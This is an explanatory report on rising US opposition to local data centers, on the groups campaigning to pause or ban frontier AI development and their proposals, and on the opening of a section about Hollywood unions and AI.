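Most Americans would oppose a new data center near their home, and opposition grew quickly between the summers of 2025 and 2026. Views of AI itself stayed about the same during part of that rise. People seem to have turned against data centers mainly because of the effects they expect on electricity bills, water and life nearby, though dislike of AI adds to the opposition.

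### The fall in support

Heatmap Pro, the research service of the energy news site Heatmap, has asked registered voters the same question four times. After reading or hearing an explanation of what data centers are, voters say whether they would support or oppose one near where they live. Opinion was about even in August 2025, with 42% opposed. Opposition rose to 52% in February 2026, 71% in May and 75% in August, so more than half of the 33-point rise came between February and May.

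Embold Research texted voters an invitation to answer the August 2026 poll online, and 2,045 did, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). People who answer a pollster's text may care more about politics than people who ignore it, so the 75% could be too high. The same bias should affect all four polls, so the rise in opposition is more reliable than any single poll's figure.

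Several other pollsters found majorities against local data centers in 2026. The table draws on Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). It also includes one exception, *Behind the Backlash* (2026) by Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises AI companies.

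| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | adults | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | 71% | about 25% |
| Change Research | April 3–7 | 2,702 voters | 65% | 25–26% |
| Milltown Partners | May 10–20 | 6,872 voters | 34% | 38% |
| University of Virginia | published in June | 3,200 adults | 65% | under 20% |
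| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adults | 61% | 14% |

Gallup's figure is much higher than Annenberg's for the same month because Gallup made people choose a side, while Annenberg let them say they neither supported nor opposed a data center. Among the people who did take a side in Annenberg's spring survey, 70% were opposed (49 out of every 70), almost exactly Gallup's result. By the summer, the share was 81% (61 out of every 75).

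The option of a middle answer can't explain Milltown's result, because fewer than half of the respondents who took a side were opposed. Milltown recruited respondents from online panels and polled extra voters in five states with current projects. Neither fact obviously explains the 37-point gap between its result and that of Heatmap's poll from the same month.

Opposition may now be levelling off. The Texas Politics Project (2026) found 57% of Texan voters opposed in August, the same as in June. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reports the same figure nationally in late November, but it can't show whether opposition has fallen without earlier results from the same question.

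### Is this opposition to AI?

The Annenberg surveys are the best evidence on this because they covered both data centers and AI. In the four months between them, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, well beyond the roughly 5-point margin of error for such a change. The share of people expecting AI to harm the country did not change significantly (42%, then 39%), and neither did the demand for more regulation.

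Pessimism about AI didn't grow, so it can't explain the rise in opposition to data centers. Many opponents of data centers aren't pessimistic about AI. Even if all of the 39% who expected AI's overall effect to be negative were among the 61% who opposed a local data center, that would leave 22 points, so at least 36% of opponents did not expect a negative effect. The same calculation for the spring gives a minimum of 14%.

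Annenberg also compared people by how much they use AI. Among those who hadn't used it in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64% and 60%. This suggests that opposition to data centers doesn't come mainly from pessimism about AI. Age may hide part of the link between the two, because young adults use AI a lot and were also the most opposed to data centers, at 70%.

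Change Research tested whether mentioning AI increases opposition to data centers. Some voters read that data centers power technologies such as AI, and others read only that they store and process data. Opposition to building them in the United States was 55% with the mention of AI and 51% without it, and the wording made almost no difference to opposition at the local level. Many voters probably think of AI anyway when they hear "data center", so this test can't rule out a link between opposition to AI and opposition to data centers.

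Other surveys did find a link between views of AI and opposition to data centers. In Milltown's poll, views of AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data center did (RCPmag, *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition*, 2026). Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) found that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at the monitoring project Data Center Watch, said of opponents with no data center nearby that "what they oppose is AI" (Bove, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, 2026).

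These findings are compatible with Annenberg's, because views of AI can affect who opposes data centers without explaining why opposition grew. Alternatively, people who already disliked AI may have only recently connected it with data centers. But for that to explain the whole 12-point rise, opposition among the roughly 40% of Americans who are pessimistic about AI would have had to rise by about 30 points. Annenberg could check this by comparing the change in opposition among pessimists with the change among everyone else.

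Critics of AI also target data centers because they can sometimes block them. Residents have no say in whether a company releases a new chatbot, but a company that wants to build a data center in their town often needs permission from a council that holds public meetings. People who oppose AI in general and people who only want a quiet street can both speak at those meetings.

### What people came to believe

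Americans' beliefs about the local effects of data centers changed a great deal in 2026. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares a Pew survey from January with one of 10,548 adults that ended in August.

| Data centers are "mostly bad" for | January | August | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
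| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Many people were forming an opinion for the first time. In January, a quarter of adults had heard nothing about data centers (Pew Research Center, 2026). Among those who had heard a lot, 67% thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little (Pew Research Center, *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative*, 2026). News about data centers may have turned people against them, but people who already objected may have followed the news more closely.

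Voters also increasingly blamed data centers for rising electricity prices. Heatmap Pro gave them about a dozen possible causes, and the share who blamed new data centers "a lot" rose from 28% in August 2025 to more than half in May 2026 (Heatmap, *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*, 2026). That increase moved data centers from near the bottom of the list to the top.

Electricity bills may still matter less than the general effect on a neighborhood. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans what a large data center would do to their area and whether they would support one. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that the expected effect on quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, including electricity prices. Beliefs about quality of life also worsened the most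 in Pew's surveys. But "quality of life" is so broad that part of the YouGov survey result may be circular, because people may say a data center would make life worse simply because they don't want one.

### Electricity bills

A household's electricity bill covers power and the grid that delivers it, and a large new user can raise the cost of both. When demand rises, grid operators have to use more expensive power plants. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed usually sets the price paid to all of them, so everyone's electricity costs more. A data center may also need new power lines and substations, and the utility can add their cost to all its customers' bills.

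The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found 130 transmission projects approved in 2024 purely to connect data centers in seven states of the PJM grid, which covers much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. NationofChange reports that the projects cost about $4.3 billion and that utilities recovered more than 95% of this through general charges instead of billing the companies that requested the connections.

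A data center can also lower bills, because it pays towards costs that the utility would have had anyway. Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $C$, sells $Q$ units of electricity and charges everyone the same price per unit. A data center adds costs of $c$ and buys $q$ units. The price goes from $C/Q$ to

$$\frac{C+c}{Q+q}$$

which is higher only if $c/q$ is greater than $C/Q$. In other words, bills rise if each unit for the data center costs more to supply than the average unit did before. Take a utility with costs of $500 million and sales of 5 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so that its price is 10 cents. A data center buys another 1 billion kWh. If supplying it costs $80 million, the price falls to 9.7 cents. If the utility has to build a power plant and supplying it costs $200 million, the price rises to 11.7 cents.

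Studies disagree about how much data centers raise electricity bills. According to a Bloomberg analysis cited by Bove, wholesale electricity costs more than doubled in areas with data centers. But Bove says the effect in most of the country has probably been small compared with storm damage and utilities' own investments. Wholesale electricity is only part of a household's bill, so doubling its cost doesn't double the bill. Amazon promotes research concluding that its data centers do not raise rates. The company has an interest in that result, but it could be true where the grid has spare capacity.

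Electricity prices were also rising before the AI boom. According to Heatmap, the national average rose 21% between November 2020 and November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Utilities were replacing old equipment, and in the West they were paying for wildfire insurance and burying power lines. Data centers have clearly added to prices in a few areas, above all in PJM, and market experts expect this to spread unless regulators change who pays. But voters in most regions blame data centers more than any other cause, so many probably overestimate how much data centers have raised their own bills so far.

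Individual bills are poor evidence either way. A man in Oneonta, New York, told reporters that his bill had risen from $250 in October 2025 to $529 in July 2026. He compared an autumn month with a summer one, so air conditioning may account for some of the increase.

### Water, noise, land and tax breaks

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the data center has to remove. Evaporative cooling uses up water that the operator has to keep replacing. A closed-loop system saves water by recirculating the same liquid, but it can use more electricity. A town that insists on low water use may therefore end up with higher electricity use.

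A data center cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 1.5 litres of water for each kWh of electricity it used, because evaporating a litre absorbs about 0.68 kWh of heat. This is a rough upper limit for evaporative cooling. Running at 100 megawatts all year, the data center would use 876 million kWh and about 1.3 billion litres. At the worldwide average Amazon reports, 0.12 litres per kWh, it would use about 105 million litres. Both figures could be right for different buildings, and residents can't learn much from an average about the one proposed for their county. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) points out that companies don't report water use consistently for individual sites.

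Emmet Penney, an energy researcher at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, told Heatmap that worries about water will turn out to be minor, as he thinks worries about nuclear waste did. That may be true nationally, but a single large user could still strain a small town's supply in a drought.

Neighbors also object to noise, traffic and the loss of land. Some companies run gas turbines on site, which adds air pollution. SpaceX's AI division installed more turbines at a Mississippi data center while facing a lawsuit over alleged breaches of the Clean Air Act, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*.

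More communities now face these changes for the first time. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) reports that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas. Of the planned ones, 67% are in rural areas and 39% are in counties that have no data centers. A large windowless building stands out more among fields than in an industrial district. In Heatmap's February poll, net support was −20 among rural Republicans and −8 among urban and suburban Republicans.

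Opponents also see tax breaks for data centers as unfair. Many states exempt servers from sales tax, so larger data centers get larger tax breaks. NationofChange cites state estimates that put the yearly losses at $2.5 billion in Georgia, $1.6 billion in Virginia and $1 billion in Texas. VanderHart (2026) reports that nearly 75% of voters in Oregon oppose such tax breaks.

### What people argue on Reddit

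Koyama and colleagues studied how people discuss data centers on Reddit. They searched for terms such as "data center" and "server farms", and had 798 posts with 102,328 comments after removing irrelevant posts. Two engineers agreed on rules for sorting posts into "against", "favor" and "none", and labelled 300 of them by hand. The researchers then had a language model, DeepSeek v3.1, label the whole set. Agreement between the two engineers was 0.79, and the model's average agreement with them was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

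The model put 31% of posts in "against", 12% in "favor" and 57% in "none". Posts against data centers drew 8.5 times as many comments as posts in favor. The researchers grouped the opposing posts by theme:

| Theme | Share of opposing posts |
|---|---|
| Use of water and electricity | 43% |
| Secrecy and disputed approvals | 34% |
| Political calls for a pause | 13% |
| Who benefits and who pays | 8% |

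Most of the polls missed the second theme. People objected to how officials and companies made decisions, for example when a Canadian province courted a huge data center while warning residents about power shortages. Cheaper electricity wouldn't resolve that complaint. The most popular posts weren't typical of the rest, because many were about a few news stories, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause.

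The sorting rules probably inflate both the opposition and the first theme. Any post that raised a concern about water or electricity counted as "against", even if its writer would accept a data center with better cooling, and so did news of a rejected project. Of the 96 posts labeled "favor", the researchers kept only 12 when they looked for themes, because the others had no clear theme or were in the wrong group. The ratio of opponents to supporters is therefore unreliable. Koyama and colleagues also warn that Reddit users don't represent the communities affected.

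### "Not in my backyard"

"Not in my backyard" describes people who accept that something should exist but don't want it near them. Milltown's poll seems to contradict this as an explanation for opposition to data centers, because only 8% of opponents said they knew of one near their home (Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026)).

That figure counts only people who know of a data center nearby. Pew Research Center calculates that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a working data center, so many must live near one without knowing it. Bove gives the same 8% for Americans in general, so opponents are no more likely than other people to know of one nearby. Pew also found that people who live near data centers have much the same views of their effects as everyone else.

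The 8% doesn't refute the "backyard" explanation either. Pollsters are asking about a new data center, and people who have none nearby can still oppose having one built there. A better test is whether people who oppose a data center close to home would accept it elsewhere. Change Research asked about three distances.

| Opposed to building data centers | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
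| Across the United States | 14% | 42% | 53% |
| In the local area | 26% | 52% | 65% |
| On property near home | 40% | 64% | 73–74% |

If everyone who opposes data centers nationally also opposes one near home, then 26 of the 40 percentage points of local opposition in March 2025, or 65%, came from people who did not oppose data centers nationally. By April 2026 that share had fallen to about 28%. Most local opposition was therefore "not in my backyard" opposition in early 2025, but a year later most local opponents didn't want more data centers anywhere in the country.

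### The case for data centers

Supporters of data centers mostly point to the local economy. In Gallup's follow-up survey, 55% of them mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. President Trump has similarly said that communities that turn data centers away are choosing poverty, as TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports.

Building a data center creates construction jobs, but running one takes far fewer workers. The head of a robotics company, which sells a product meant to ease labor shortages, told Axios that builders face a severe one. If he is right, some of the construction jobs will go to people from elsewhere or to people who already had work. The tax argument depends on whether companies would have come without a tax break. Georgia's is valued at $2.5 billion a year, but the state loses that revenue only if the companies would have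 built there anyway.

The national argument for data centers is that the United States needs them to stay ahead of China in AI. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, has called halting their construction "civilizational suicide". But the whole country would share this benefit while one county puts up with the building, and no single data center is likely to determine which country leads. Americans also don't seem to expect the benefit. In the Annenberg survey, the share who thought AI would help the country compete with China was 38 points smaller than the share who thought it would hurt.

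Much of the opposition to data centers depends on the terms offered. In Echelon Insights' *August 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026), likely voters favored a local ban by 52% to 33%, but preferred to allow data centers if the offer covered things like electricity rates and property taxes. The power source also matters. *NEW POLLING* (2026), from the advocacy group Climate Power, found net support of +25 for data centers that run on clean energy and −16 for those that run on fossil fuels.

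The University of Virginia researchers asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. The researchers estimated that paying this to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million, and it would satisfy only about half of the non-supporters. About 22% of non-supporters, or 18% of all adults surveyed, would need more than $1 million. Some of them may have been bargaining, but the rest come close to opposing data centers on principle.

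## Who campaigns to pause or stop AI development, and what do they want?

Seven organisations lead the campaigns to pause, ban or democratically control AI development in the United States and Britain. The oldest dates from 2023, and those with published finances have small budgets. Some want a temporary pause in training frontier AI, others want a permanent ban, and one wants ordinary citizens to decide. Most of their protests have drawn no more than a few hundred people.

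### The organisations

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded **PauseAI** in 2023. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, traces PauseAI's demand for a temporary pause to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. PauseAI holds only legal protests, trains volunteers and helps people write to politicians. By mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries and had spent under $600,000 in total.

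**PauseAI US** is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI*, citing the organisation's tax filing, puts its 2024 revenue at $288,319. In a fundraising post, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore reported a yearly budget of $440,000 and a staff of three. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant, which would cover a little under half of that budget.

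Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded **Stop AI** in 2024 after a quarrel with PauseAI over whether to break the law. Elmore told Fortune (2026) that she had "kicked them out" of PauseAI. Stop AI favours civil disobedience, and in February 2025 police arrested three of its protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI. The group calls itself non-violent and denounced Kirchner in November 2025 over alleged threats against OpenAI staff. Five people now lead it.

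**Stop the AI Race** grew out of a hunger strike by its founder, Michael Trazzi, outside the London offices of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. It marches on AI companies in San Francisco and asks their chief executives to promise to pause development if their competitors do.

**ControlAI** began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup. It tries to prevent superintelligence through advertising and lobbying, and holds no demonstrations. It once flew a blimp over an AI summit. According to Transformer, its main achievement is persuading British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

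**Pull the Plug** started in Britain at the end of 2025. Its founders were Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. Its *About Us* page lists a team of five, who raise money from members, foundations and individual donors. The group wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, where groups of ordinary people hear from experts and then make decisions, and to carry out those decisions.

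**Irreplaceable** is the newest of the seven. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions launched it in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

Some of these groups reject the label "anti-AI". Pull the Plug says it is not against technology, and PauseAI's supporters say they oppose only artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at most mental work. All seven groups still want to slow or restrict AI, or to give the public the power to do so.

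### What each demand would do

| Demand | Who makes it | What would start it | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause by companies | Stop the AI Race | Promises from every major AI company | Independent auditors | One company resuming |
| Pause by treaty | PauseAI | A treaty among all UN members | A new international agency | Proof of safety and democratic control |
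| Freeze | Irreplaceable | Pressure on Congress and companies | Congress | Federal rules on AI |
| Ban on superintelligence | Signatories of the October 2025 statement | Government action | Left open | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Permanent ban on AGI | Stop AI | Government action | Governments | Nothing |
| Binding citizens' assemblies | Pull the Plug | Government funding | The British government | The assembly would decide |

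PauseAI has the most detailed plan of the seven. PauseAI (2024) proposed stopping the training of general models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, unless developers could guarantee their safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, or if its developers expected it to outperform GPT-4. Several companies had surpassed GPT-4 by the time of the next version, in which PauseAI (2025) replaced GPT-4 in the headline demand with "the most powerful general AI systems".

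The limit on calculations is the easiest of the three to check. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Reaching the limit takes

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000\times 4\times 10^{14}} = 2.5\times 10^{6}\text{ seconds}$$

or about 29 days. With 100 chips it would take eight years. Anyone who wants to cross the line quickly therefore needs thousands of chips and a large power supply, and PauseAI would look for both through chip tracking, energy monitoring, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

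A fixed limit on computing weakens as training methods improve. If the calculations needed for a given ability halve every year, then in three years a developer could match a model that is forbidden today with an eighth of the computing, well under the limit. PauseAI foresaw this and suggested restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and the development of faster chips. These restrictions would go much further than pausing a few companies, because governments would have to police research papers.

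PauseAI would let training resume under strong democratic control once developers could prove it safe, but accepts that this may never happen. Its "temporary" pause could therefore last as long as the permanent ban that Stop AI demands, though evidence of safety could end only the pause. In this report's terms, PauseAI's opposition is outcome-conditional, while Stop AI's is closer to principled.

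Other treaty proposals differ mainly in when they would stop development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes letting companies keep training until government AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable, when the institutes could order a pause. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could sign such a treaty because it would not expect a pause to happen. But the institutes would have to recognise a dangerous model before it did any damage.

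The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, would not wait for such a judgement. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes MIRI's plan for an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research. An earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), sets out a draft treaty that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

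Stop the AI Race asks for less and needs no treaty. Its demand, as quoted by the novelist Robin Sloan, is that every chief executive "must publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major lab "credibly does the same". A company that made this promise would not have to pause until its competitors agreed to, so executives have less reason to refuse. According to the group, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would be open to it.

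A pause is difficult to arrange because every major company has to agree. If there were eight companies and each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all eight would agree would be only 0.9⁸, or 43%. Their decisions aren't independent, though, because one executive's promise makes it easier for the next to promise, and campaigners are counting on that.

Pull the Plug wants an assembly to decide AI policy, which could lead to almost any result. The assembly might vote to ban superintelligence or to build more data centers. Its decisions would bind only Britain, while most of the leading AI companies are American.

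### Rivals, lost benefits and enforcement

Critics of a pause most often object that a country that pauses will fall behind one that doesn't. PauseAI partly agrees with them. It wants the United States to pause immediately, but it doesn't expect any country to give up its advantage for long, so it also wants a treaty. The Existential Risk Observatory says a treaty would need both the United States and China. David Abecassis of MIRI points out that former enemies have formed defensive coalitions against an urgent common threat. But those countries agreed that the threat was real, and governments do not yet agree that superintelligence is a threat.

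A protester at PauseAI's November march in London compared a ban on superintelligence to the international ban on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The two cases are similar in that a few companies made most CFCs and a few now make most advanced AI chips. However, manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, while a country that gives up superintelligence has no other way to get the benefits it hopes for.

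A pause would also delay benefits, including medical ones. PauseAI would exempt narrow systems, such as software that finds cancer in images, but researchers also use general models. A few years' delay will seem worthwhile to someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10%, but not to someone who puts it near zero.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose has argued that a pause could make things more dangerous when it ends, because chips would keep improving in the meantime. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, developers could start training with four times as much after a four-year pause, and their models' abilities might jump suddenly. PauseAI answers in *Mitigating pause failures* that it would pause hardware improvements too. To critics who say that safety researchers need new models to study, it replies that the agency it proposes could approve some training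 runs. That exception makes enforcement harder, because a company could present an ordinary training run as safety research.

Supporters of a treaty are least sure about how to enforce it. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes many of its thresholds as best guesses.

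### From the open letter to Downing Street

The March 2023 letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no company stopped. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023). Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to pause development, and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

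Early protests were small. Two people attended PauseAI's first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind in 2023, and dozens came when PauseAI joined a group called No AGI outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*.

In September 2025 a few campaigners went on hunger strike. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that Reichstadter began one outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic on 1 September. Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind. He told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him and that pressuring a company means "coming every day" and "actually being annoying". The hunger strikers made demands of companies, whereas climate activists who have used the same tactic usually address governments.

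The Future of Life Institute published its statement on superintelligence that October. Signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, but signatories of this statement wanted a prohibition with no set end date. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it.

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the peak crowd at 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. Three weeks later, Stop the AI Race planned a march to Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI in San Francisco.

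Support for PauseAI jumped in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days. PauseAI also held an emergency protest at Downing Street, the British prime minister's office. More than 70 parliamentarians were also pressing the prime minister to back international safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

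Irreplaceable organised a walkout on 20 October in 50 American cities and campuses. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI. If every place had drawn as many, the national total would have been about 1,200.

Campaigners marched for an international treaty on 14 November. A week later, PauseAI's British branch drew about 1,000 people, most of them young, to a march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. The marchers also demanded a treaty.

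Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion took the same route on 5 December for the March Against the Machines. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that hundreds of demonstrators marched behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The demonstrators spoke about jobs and inequality as well as data centers, according to Kumar (2026) in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*.

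### People who fear extinction and people who object to present harms

People joined the February march for many different reasons. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while a lecturer who had won a court case against Apple talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies use their work without permission. Many marchers brought up data centers and water. American protests are similarly mixed. *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* quotes the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants in Stop the AI Race's protests come from the AI safety community and half from groups such as opponents of data centers.

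Both camps distrust the companies and want them to slow down, so they can march together without agreeing on why. Lurken told Transformer that "there's good points on both sides". Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support her view, since participants who read warnings of extinction did not become less worried about present harms.

The two camps find it much harder to agree on a remedy. A pause in training new frontier models would not remove an illustrator's pictures from existing models or stop an employer from replacing staff with software already on sale. A law that fully protected artists and workers could still leave companies free to build superintelligence. One measure in PauseAI's proposal, a ban on training models on copyrighted material, would serve both camps by protecting artists and slowing development.

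Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists many harms, including surveillance, misinformation and damage to the environment, but not extinction. It invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. This broad appeal could attract people who would never attend a PauseAI march, but it could also put off others. Sloan writes that he would not have joined a march about "AI BAD" and came because Stop the AI Race had one clear demand that companies could meet.

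Some people who fear extinction don't want a broad alliance. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the writer Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement would come to rely on simplistic slogans and push unworkable policies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects poorly informed allies to overwhelm the experts, and gives the dispute over data centers' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks such critics underestimate the public. PauseAI US takes a middle course, welcoming people with any worry about AI if they support its solutions. It tries to appeal to both parties so that AI doesn't become as partisan as climate change.

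Campaigns on AI need not be partisan. The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* reports that the signatories of the Pro-Human Declaration, a statement on AI, include a teachers' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist. However, agreeing on a law is much harder than signing a joint statement.

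Some of the bitterest quarrels are among people who all fear that AI could cause human extinction. A Stop AI protester interrupted a conference of effective altruists, a community that funds much AI safety research, to call a speaker a murderer. A sympathetic reader of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* begged Stop AI to drop its claim that the chance of extinction is above 99%, because PauseAI's supporters couldn't endorse it. ControlAI attacks the main funder of AI safety research.

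They also disagree about whether unpopular tactics help. Rogers cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, but Social Change Lab credits them with raising the issue's profile and thereby helping more moderate groups win policy changes. That would be a positive radical flank effect. PauseAI fears the opposite and refuses to work with Stop AI.

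### Why are the marches so small?

About 1,000 people joined PauseAI's November march in a city of nine million, although 72% of Britons say laws would make them more comfortable with AI. Answering a poll takes less effort than marching. Stop AI acknowledged in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that clicking a response in a poll "is low-commitment", and that it expected most Americans not to feel strongly yet.

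Two Dutch researchers, Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema, measured how a large movement loses people between sympathy and protest. They studied a 1983 demonstration in The Hague against nuclear missiles. About three-quarters of the people they surveyed sympathised with the cause. Campaigners had reached about three-quarters of those sympathisers, a sixth of the people reached wanted to take part, and a third of those actually went. Multiplying the steps gives

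$$\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{1}{3}\approx 3\%$$

In London, 3% would be about 280,000 people. But over the last two steps, one in 18 of the sympathisers whom campaigners reached went to the demonstration. At that rate, PauseAI would need to reach only 18,000 sympathisers to get 1,000 marchers. Tens of thousands had signed up in September, so PauseAI's turnout looks roughly normal for the number of people it had reached, though it hadn't reached most of the people who share its concerns.

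The comparison is rough because the Dutch campaign had help from churches, unions and political parties, and it opposed a particular decision about missiles. Also, many of PauseAI's new supporters may live far from London, and some of the marchers had probably never signed up.

Personal connections may matter more than conviction in whether people join a protest movement. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi in 1964. Those who went believed in the cause about as strongly as those who withdrew, but they were more likely to know other participants and to have been activists before. Few people know anyone in PauseAI, which may be why Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable recruit through unions, climate groups and universities.

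Elmore has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". For years, most of the movement's early supporters tried to influence AI from jobs in companies, government and think tanks, and the movement had little experience of organising crowds.

Waging Nonviolence (2025) argues that movements often need a shocking event, as Chernobyl was for opponents of nuclear power, and a leader who can turn scattered grievances into one story. Opponents of AI had neither by mid-2025. Coxon's resignation came closer to such an event, though it was a warning rather than a disaster. It brought in tens of thousands of sign-ups and, two months later, about 1,000 marchers.

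A marcher also has little reason to think that one more person will bring about a treaty between the United States and China. Residents can sometimes block a data center, which may partly explain why local opposition has grown faster than the campaign for a pause, even though the possible harm from a data center is much smaller.

However, turnout is rising. PauseAI's London protests grew from a few dozen people in the summer of 2025 to 300 in February 2026, with Pull the Plug's help, and about 1,000 that November. The last two figures imply that turnout doubled roughly every five months. Two marches can't establish a trend, but if that rate continued, PauseAI would need almost three more years to bring out 100,000 people. Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who told Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* that she had put her astrophysics degree on hold to campaign, thinks humanity could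 be extinct sooner than that, in two years.

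## What have workers and artists gained by resisting AI?

Unions have won rules on how employers may use AI, such as a performer's right to refuse to be digitally copied and to receive minimum pay when an employer uses a copy. They have seldom kept AI out of a workplace, and Hollywood's unions have not stopped studios from licensing old scripts and performances to train it. Freelance artists, who usually have no single employer to strike against, have won less, and their gains have come mostly from courts, politicians and customers.

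### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

American film and television writers went on strike on 2 May 2023 and could return to work 148 days later, on 27 September (DLA Piper, 2023). Actors struck for 118 days, from 14 July to 9 November. Their unions, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA, both bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services. The two sides also disagreed about pay, staffing and streaming income, so AI alone doesn't explain how long the strikes lasted.

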